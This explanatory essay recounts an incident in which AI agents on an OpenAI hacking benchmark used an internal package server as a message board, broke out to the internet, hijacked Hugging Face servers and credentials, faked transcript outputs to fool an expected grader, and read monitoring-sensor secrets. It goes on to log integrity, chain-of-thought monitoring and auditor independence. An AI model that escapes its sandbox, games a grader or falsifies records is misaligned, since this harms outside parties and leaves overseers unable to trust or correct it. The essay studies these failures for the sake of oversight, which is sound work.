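The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must exploit a given software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a secret string that proves the attack worked. OpenAI ran the test in isolated environments and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' maximum capabilities. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal server called Artifactory. They used this server to leave each other messages, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

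OpenAI's staff had seen this behaviour weeks earlier, according to the company's technical report on the incident, published on 26 August. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline and preserved the evidence. Tests resumed on a rebuilt server on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped that the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats these episodes as missed warnings, which is fair, since the alerts worked and people read them.

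The agents were back on the internet by 8 July. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials, which work like passwords, in a public dataset and posted them on a new message board. On 11 July agents began running commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from end to end. It had already told the police, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know which model was behind them.

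On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Two days later another alert went off at OpenAI because agents were attacking the company's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

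California's lawsuit says that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI's report describes something closer to a joint discovery, in which Hugging Face knew what an unidentified intruder had done, and OpenAI knew that its agents had misbehaved but not where they had been.

The Medicare portal case took much longer to discover. AI agents gained access to the portal in June 2026, but the access was not discovered until August, and Australia received a report in September. Evidence can be lost during delays like this. For example, if a portal's operator deleted access logs after sixty days, the June logs would be gone by the time a report arrived in September.

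### Two investigations

OpenAI's investigators had five weeks and free access to the company's systems. They reviewed chains of thought, actions and outputs from millions of model runs, including runs from training. OpenAI also hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings.

Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, jointly conducted the outside investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says the period began on 7 July, and almost all the evidence the investigators saw dates from then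 or later.) They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, to which OpenAI had restricted access. OpenAI supplied everything they read: about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from the main message board.

OpenAI had picked the first batch of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators tested how complete the batch was. They took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI ran a larger version of the test and concluded that the batch covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then handed over nearly 1,200 transcripts, some duplicates of the first batch. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that produced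 them and another six to a likely author.

The test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. One agent's transcript lost a section when its environment reset, and the agent was puzzled to find messages on the board that it had written but did not remember.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's report, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

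The two reports differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Hugging Face's staff had also concluded that the agents were looking for answers, and one staff member told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues, however, think most of the agents wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automatic grader worked.

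Many of the tasks seem to have been impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, OpenAI found, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from that group. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt, the agents had a universal cheat, a way of calculating the flags without hacking anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a grader would check their transcripts and reject any flag they had got the wrong way. They therefore wanted to learn how to fool it. (In fact OpenAI's grader did not check transcripts, so they could simply have submitted the flags.)

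An AI model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The main motive was labelled as the grader for about 60% of them and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. These percentages are uncertain because the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully and the two motives overlap. The distinction still matters for prevention, because better protection for answer keys would stop agents seeking answers but not those trying to deceive whoever checks their work.

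The more serious disagreement is about the records. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found faked commands or outputs in at least 96 of their transcripts, about 7%. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes they found were small, obvious trials. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs from the ones it gave the investigators, but OpenAI does not say so. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

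They acknowledge several limits to their findings. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the server, so they could not rule out that agents had changed its contents, though they thought this unlikely. They saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, and had to accept OpenAI's assurance that nothing critical was missing. They did not know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things.

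The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the evidence, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. One Sol assistant overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators did not notice Sol lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

OpenAI's report states fewer limits explicitly. It often says the company found no evidence of a problem, such as the agents affecting other data held by the storage service. It also says a review of how staff handled alignment incidents was still under way.

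The terms of the outside investigation limited its independence. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove any non-public information and allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation on such restrictive terms, and wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

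Even so, the investigators contradicted their host on two important points, which suggests that the exercise was worthwhile. But every record they read came from OpenAI, so they were like an inspector at the paint factory who reads the owner's stock book very closely.

### Making records trustworthy

An outsider who receives a log from a company needs to know that nobody has changed it since. The standard tool for this is a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a one-letter change gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a *hash chain*, the logging program calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

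h₁ = H(entry 1)

h₂ = H(h₁ followed by entry 2)

h₃ = H(h₂ followed by entry 3).

Suppose an agent copies 400 files, and somebody later changes the entry to show it copied none. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Fingerprint | Text after the edit | Recalculated fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 Agent 12 opens the database | 7c1e | Unchanged | 7c1e |
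| 2 | 09:05 Agent 12 copies 400 files | b904 | 09:05 Agent 12 copies 0 files | 61d3 |
| 3 | 09:10 Agent 12 logs off | 2fa8 | Unchanged | e05b |

If the editor changes only the text, anyone who recalculates the second fingerprint will get 61d3 instead of the b904 recorded in the log. If the editor replaces b904 with 61d3, the third fingerprint no longer matches, because the program calculated it from b904. If the editor replaces that one too, the log is consistent throughout but ends with e05b instead of 2fa8, and only someone who kept a copy of 2fa8 can detect the change.

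Another party therefore has to hold the copy. A company could send its latest fingerprint to an auditor or a regulator every hour without revealing the log's contents. Anyone tampering with the log could then avoid detection only by limiting the changes to entries made since the last fingerprint was sent. An hour would have been short enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from their first command to administrator access across several groups of servers.

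If the agent instead copies the 400 files by a route that the logging program does not cover, the log has only two entries, for opening the database and logging off. Both fingerprints are correct and the auditor's copy matches. A hash chain cannot reveal the missing event, because the program calculates the fingerprints only from what it writes down. A chain would not have exposed the "SPOOFTEST" output either, because that output was already false when the system recorded it.

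The logging program also has to be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, agents read 956 secrets belonging to OpenAI, including credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

The agents also had problems with their own records. One set up a program that posted regular signals to the message board, so that a gap in the signals would show when its environment had reset. Regular signals in a company's log would reveal missing stretches in the same way. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign their messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys for checking signatures. A signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote a message, but not that the message is true. It also helps only if someone checks it, and at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

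If one party never logged an event, an investigator needs someone else's record to find it. Hugging Face's records are the obvious choice here. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how the published accounts changed over time and relays Hugging Face's timeline.

| Event (UTC) | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues | Hugging Face, relayed by Dubach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents control an outside sandbox | 9 July, 08:30 | Morning of 9 July | 9 July, 04:01 |
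| An agent finds Hugging Face credentials | 10 July, 09:41 | 10 July, about 09:40 | – |
| A Hugging Face server discloses its settings | 11 July, 04:38 | 11 July, about 04:40 | 11 July |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face server | 11 July, 16:07 | 11 July, about 16:00 | – |
| Hugging Face cuts off access | – | 13 July | 13 July |

OpenAI and the outside investigators agree almost to the minute, but both were working from OpenAI's data. The first row is the most useful because the sources differ there. Dubach reports that Hugging Face recovered a command that was run at 04:01 with full control of an outside sandbox. OpenAI's table gives 08:30 as the time agents first ran code on a rented sandbox. If this was the same sandbox, OpenAI's account starts more than four hours late. The table lists the first *confirmed* events, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI hid anything,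 but no one could have found the gap from OpenAI's records alone.

Both companies have revised their published accounts since July. Dubach points out that corrections are harmless if they are dated, because readers can still see what each company knew at the time. In a good log, the company likewise adds a correction as a new entry and leaves the old one unchanged.

### What European law requires

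The EU's AI Act requires logs mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Their makers and the organisations that use them must keep any logs they control for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

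The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is one of them. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to keep technical documentation, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. On 2 August 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI learned of the break-in, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who violate these rules.

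Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed, a developer should send a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days for most reports. Under the code, developers should also keep their incident records for at least five years.

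If the code covered the break-in, OpenAI's five days would have run from 20 July to 25 July. The code may not have applied, because the Act exempts research and testing on models before they go on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already on sale.

The Act's articles on logging do not require a hash chain or a copy held by an outsider, so a company can comply with a log that its own staff could rewrite without detection.

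### Chain of thought as evidence

The agents' chains of thought gave investigators unusually clear evidence of whether the agents knew they were doing something wrong, which commands alone don't show. One agent wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another recognised that the attack was outside its task but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none in which an agent actually alerted one.

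The agents may have written so openly in their chains of thought because they did not expect the grader to read them. While planning to falsify a transcript, one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Training models on their chains of thought could also teach them to hide things there, and OpenAI says it tries to avoid doing so.

Earlier experiments found that models often don't mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39% of the time.

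Suppose 100 of 200 runs involve cheating, and no honest run contains a confession. If models confess in 80% of the dishonest runs, 20 of the 120 runs without a confession are dishonest, or 17%. If they confess in only 25%, 75 of the 175 runs without a confession are dishonest, or 43%, which is not much lower than the 50% an investigator would have assumed before reading any of them. A confession is therefore strong evidence of cheating at either rate, but the lack of one is good evidence of honesty only if models usually confess when they cheat.

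A multiple-choice question with a hint is much easier than breaking into a company, though. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models have more trouble hiding their intentions when a task is too hard to do without writing out the steps. An attack that took days and hundreds of agents was probably that hard. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor reading a model's chain of thought caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one given only the model's actions. But when they penalised a model for thoughts about cheating in its chain of thought, it learned to cheat without writing those thoughts down.

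OpenAI now plans to monitor chains of thought wherever its models use tools. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the attack, and the alert of 27 June had reached responders without stopping anything. Future models may also know about the monitoring, since they could read about this incident and learn that investigators relied on chains of thought. The agents at Hugging Face had read a paper about the test and spent days trying to beat a check they thought the paper described.

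This kind of evidence may already be getting weaker, since OpenAI's September 2026 system card reports that GPT-6 Astra incriminates itself in its chain of thought less often than Sol. Some of the difference may be because Astra also broke fewer rules. To tell how much, an outsider would need to compare the chain of thought with the agent's commands and with logs from the systems it contacted.

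## Outside auditors in Gujarat's factories and at AI companies

An outsider should compare an agent's chain of thought with other companies' logs. In most industries, the company under inspection chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor then depends on that company for next year's work, so a lenient auditor may win more business than an honest one. Economists measured the effect of this conflict of interest in the Indian state of Gujarat, and their results are a useful guide to the audits that AI companies began to arrange in autumn 2026.

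### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that Gujarat's High Court had created in 1996. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified auditor every year. The auditor had to visit in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the waste water and chimney gases, and send a report to the state regulator. An audit firm could not keep a client for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw a dishonest firm's certificate. But factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

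The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers picked about half of the plants at random and changed four things for them over two years:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a common pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees
- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings
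- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. Towards the end, the engineers also checked a sample of those plants without warning the auditors.

The auditors chosen by the factories reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles. They placed 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The engineers found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant, compared with about 5% in the reformed group.

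The regulator could use the paint-factory formula to calculate how likely compliance was after a pass. Where plants chose their auditors, about 56% of readings actually met the limit. If auditors passed all of those readings, plus the ones they falsely reported as meeting the limit, a pass raised the probability of compliance only to about 66%. In the reformed group, a pass raised it from about 62% to 92%.

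Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and the same firm reported considerably more violations at the plants the researchers had assigned to it, so honest firms volunteering for the reformed system can't fully explain the difference.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the reformed plants was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is because plants just over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When the regulator acted on readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities over 70% of the time, compared with under 10% for readings less than one and a half times the limit.

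### How far the result carries

Duflo and colleagues made four changes at once, so their experiment cannot isolate the effect of each. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. They warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the engineers began to collude with the auditors. About 30% of plants in each group filed no report in a typical year, so even honest auditors left part of the industry unexamined.

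Applying the result to AI requires more caution. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so a second engineer could repeat a reading a few days later. Nobody has an equivalent measure of a model's willingness to deceive its developer. Two competent evaluators may honestly disagree about it, and a bonus for matching another evaluator's result could reward conformity instead of accuracy. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms working in the first year. The whole field of AI evaluation has a few dozen organisations, one industry observer told NPR, and qualified people with no ties to the companies they would assess are hard to find.

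The direction of the bias found in Gujarat is probably a better guide to audits of AI companies than its size. Credit rating agencies and financial auditors are also paid by the firms they judge, and Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently. They suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need a long time to learn a client's business, an arrangement that would suit AI companies.

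### From verifiable claims to assurance levels

AI researchers were already considering how to fund outside auditors in 2020. That year Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, led a large group of researchers in writing *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report that proposed ten mechanisms to help outsiders verify what AI developers say about their systems. OpenAI listed outside auditing first in its summary of the report, with a recommendation that a task force study how to conduct and fund it. The other nine included better sharing of incidents, audit trails for safety-critical uses, and precise measurement of the compute used in a project.

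Brundage later left OpenAI and founded an institute to promote auditing. In January 2026 he and his colleagues published *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes four AI assurance levels. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as outside testers do now. At higher levels they have more access, examine the company as well as its models, and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, verification is continuous and designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor, which would make it strong enough to support a treaty. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

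Some current assessments would struggle to reach even the first level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, agreed to spend five business days testing GPT-6 Astra before its release. It got four, NPR reports. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent assessment often needs at least twenty. A public grade would let readers distinguish such a short test from a six-month inspection.

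However, a high grade would reflect how thorough the audit was, not how safe the model is. A thorough audit can conclude that a system is dangerous, and its developer might still advertise "level 3" as if it were a safety rating.

### What the White House accord asks of auditors

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on what it calls "super intelligence". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises to put controls on its models, have an internal team check that they work, and bring in an outside auditor or evaluator. It also promises to set up an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

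The outside auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. If a developer intends to monitor a tenth of what its agents do, and its software does so, the auditor can truthfully report that the monitoring works as intended. The auditing clause doesn't set a minimum level of safety, define independence, or give the public a right to read the findings. The accord also leaves the choice of auditor and method to the companies, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, though they agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

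Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that two developers could keep the same promise through audits of vastly different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of commercial ties before work starts, and independent review of the auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, but the accord's wording clearly leaves the gap she describes.

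The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", and ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord* quotes him telling reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Meanwhile, signing is a public statement that a prosecutor could test, as California's attorney general is doing with OpenAI's earlier statements.

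### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had already promised more than the accord requires. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say they each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. They were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) had announced in December that Accenture would train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude and build a practice around it. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety*, Accenture expected its work with AI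 partners such as Anthropic and OpenAI to more than double within a year. An honest report that damaged Anthropic could therefore cost Accenture far more than its audit fee.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter on what independence requires. They wrote that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the companies it assesses and accept no reward that depends on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the first condition. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly but says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. That arrangement would resemble Gujarat's common pool.

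Anthropic's later agreement with METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, is better on several points. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without Anthropic's consent. The company may ask them to remove only certain information, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how it builds its models, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Anthropic puts its evaluators in three tiers, and at first only METR was in the top one. SecureBio, in the bottom tier, needs permission to publish.

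Anthropic's criteria for evaluators rule out owning its shares or taking its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but it disclosed in a report that NPR quotes that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with them because it works with their unreleased models. It also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with company staff. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, has questioned METR's independence from Anthropic in particular.

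That autumn, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. An outsider can't tell who is right without seeing the messages.

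On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, a nonprofit research group, and Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models as they run. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine four claims:

- training did not reward models for working against their developers
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
- models have not tried it during internal use
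- monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

This is a good way to organise an audit, because each claim could turn out to be false. Apollo will publish two reports, including the questions it could not assess, and OpenAI cannot demand that a finding be removed merely because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may say when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

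The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That criticism is fair, because OpenAI grants evaluators access according to what each evaluation needs, whereas an employee can follow up a rumour without showing that it falls within a project's scope. The restriction on interviews matters too, because staff may know about problems that never reached the files.

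The terms look like this beside the reformed system in Gujarat.

| Arrangement | Who selects and pays | What the auditor sees | Who learns the result | What can follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat after the reform | Researchers assign at random; a common pool pays | Waste water, chimney gases and equipment | The regulator | Warnings, closure or disconnection |
| White House accord | The company selects; payment left open | Left open | A committee of the company's board | The committee sees that the company fixes the problem |
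| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic selects and pays | Access comparable to an employee's | Rules still unsettled in September | Rules still unsettled in September |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic selects; METR uses its own money | Nearly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | The public, with narrow removals | Bad publicity |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI selects | Selected models, training data, records and staff | The public, with removals and limits on interviews | Bad publicity |

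The AI arrangements are weakest in the last column. Publicity puts some pressure on AI companies, since customers, investors and legislators read the news, but it is a weaker penalty than the loss of electricity that the dirtiest plants in Gujarat faced.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has that kind of power over American aviation, and it still failed to stop a dangerous aircraft. It must approve every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check everything. It has therefore long delegated part of the work to engineers who are employed by the manufacturer but act on the FAA's behalf. From 2009 Boeing chose those engineers itself, and they reported to Boeing managers.

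Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. In 2015 one of the engineers doing the FAA's work asked in an email whether a fault in that sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design. The FAA approved the plane in March 2017. Faulty sensor readings set off the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software, and agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion.

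A congressional committee that investigated the crashes obtained a 2016 Boeing survey of the engineers who acted for the FAA. In it, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Like the auditors in Gujarat, these engineers had a client who could affect their careers. They could see far more than any outside evaluator of AI can today, so access alone is not enough if the person who has it works for the company being checked.

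The FAA defended delegation on practical grounds. Its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion a year to do all the work itself. Congress let delegation continue, with the engineers still on the manufacturers' payroll, but in 2020 it passed a law requiring the FAA to approve each engineer a manufacturer proposes for the role and banning managers from interfering with the engineers' work.

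### Audits as rituals

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that audits often produce more comfort than knowledge. An audit that checks whether controls operate "as intended" seems consistent with his argument.

He argues, roughly, that governments and investors want assurance about things that are hard to observe, such as the quality of teaching or the risks a bank is taking. Auditors cannot observe these things directly either, or not at a reasonable cost, so they examine the organisation's own system of control. The organisation learns to keep paperwork that auditors can examine. Its staff may then treat the paperwork as a chore that has little effect on the real work, or they may neglect work that leaves no paper record. When something goes wrong, he argues, the public blames a particular auditor and asks for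 more auditing, but seldom asks whether auditing could have found the problem.

Gujarat's old system fits this description almost exactly. Auditors wrote reports in the official format, the regulator gave them a cursory look, and everyone involved privately agreed the figures were unreliable. But the same experiment is the best reply to Power, because a few changes to the auditors' incentives made the reports far more accurate and some of the water cleaner. The problem he describes seems to be common in auditing but fixable.

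The solution in Gujarat depended on measuring the pollution itself. AI auditors should likewise run their own tests and read a random sample of raw transcripts, not just confirm that a company has a monitoring policy and a team to carry it out. Power's critics can also point out that examining controls is sometimes the only option. Nobody can read everything that millions of agents write, so any audit must also examine the software that reads it.

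### Audits and trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a different complaint in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust*. She argued that the many targets, league tables and inspections meant to restore public trust in British hospitals, schools and universities could damage it. Officials choose indicators because they are easy to measure, and professionals then work to the indicator and spend less time on the patient or pupil. The public notices the distortion and the implied suspicion, and trusts the professionals less. Demands for openness may also encourage people to write evasively, because they know that strangers will read what they write.

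O'Neill wanted a more intelligent kind of accountability, in which people with enough time and expertise make independent judgments and explain them in terms the public can assess. METR's plan to publish its own account of Anthropic's risks comes closer to this than a score would.

O'Neill's critics have a strong counterexample from the same years. In 2001 an inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary found that 30 to 35 more babies had died there between 1991 and 1995 than expected at a typical unit. The surgeons had the kind of professional trust whose decline she regretted. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist, had collected figures and raised the alarm for years, but the hospital had no good system for acting on them. British heart surgeons later began to publish their results, and death rates after bypass operations fell. Better techniques no doubt explain some of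 the fall, but it at least shows that surgeons can work well under scrutiny.

O'Neill's worry about evasive writing applies to AI companies. Engineers who expect an auditor to read their messages may stop putting doubts in writing, which would make the records worse. The remedy is probably to protect staff who speak candidly. If Balesni's account is accurate, the employees it describes fear their employer, not the auditors.

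### Should the state choose the auditor?

Companies have some good reasons to choose their own auditors. They know which evaluators have the skills, they can start within weeks, and they can keep secrets among people they trust. Invited evaluators also sometimes contradict the company, as METR and Redwood Research contradicted OpenAI on two points after the Hugging Face break-in. Waiting for a state agency to build its own list of auditors could leave companies without any during a dangerous year.

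But a company that chooses its evaluator can also drop it, so an evaluator that wants more time or wider access has to consider whether asking will keep it from being invited back. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. Even an evaluator that never softens its findings may propose a narrower project, which is harder for readers to notice than a softened finding.

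Having the state assign auditors removes that pressure, and the experts who advised California in November suggested it. However, it makes auditors depend on the government instead of the company. An administration that praises self-policing might assign undemanding auditors, and one with a grudge against a company might send hostile ones. Gujarat limited this risk by assigning auditors by lottery, which is harder to abuse than an official's discretion.

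Jake Taylor, who helped set up the US government's AI testing centre, wants that centre to publish tests of frontier models and embed its own engineers in the companies. He criticises a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for a standards body funded by the AI companies, on the grounds that it would place the measuring inside the institutions being measured. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, admits that the government's first attempt in 2023 had neither the money nor the access to embed anyone. (He now runs an AI company, so he too has an interest in how the market develops.)

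Taylor dismisses the worry that publishing tests would help people evade them, because ciphers stay secure even when cryptographers publish how they work. The comparison is weak because a developer can train a model on a published test until it passes. Volkswagen similarly used its knowledge of the emissions test procedure to cheat. A public body could publish its methods and past results while keeping its current questions secret.

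The best arrangement for now would adapt Gujarat's system. A public body would license evaluators and collect a fee from every large developer. It would choose each company's main evaluator by lot, from those without commercial ties to the company, for a term of two or three years. A second evaluator would repeat part of the work, without telling the first which part. Companies could still invite anyone else they liked, and they should, because more people will find more problems.

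The main obstacle to assigning evaluators by lottery is that there are too few of them. If ten organisations in the world could assess whether a model is deceiving its developer, and seven of them had business with a particular company or needed its permission to do their research, a lottery among the other three would achieve little. Steady public funding could enlarge the pool within a few years, but the next few models will come out before then. Meanwhile, a regulator could at least forbid companies to dismiss an evaluator during an assessment and require them to publish their reasons for replacing one afterwards.

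## Proposals to verify limits on AI training between states

A government can license auditors and order companies in its own territory to admit them, but it has no such power over companies in other countries. An agreement between states to limit AI training would therefore need checks more like those in an arms treaty. Researchers have worked out such checks in some detail since 2023, although no states have yet made an agreement of this kind.

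A hypothetical rule could forbid states to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, California's threshold, without first notifying the others. States would give up little except the ability to train such models without warning. But in one respect the rule would be harder to check than the INF Treaty's ban, because large training runs would remain legal. An inspector who found one would still have to work out whether it matched a notice.

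### Counting the chips

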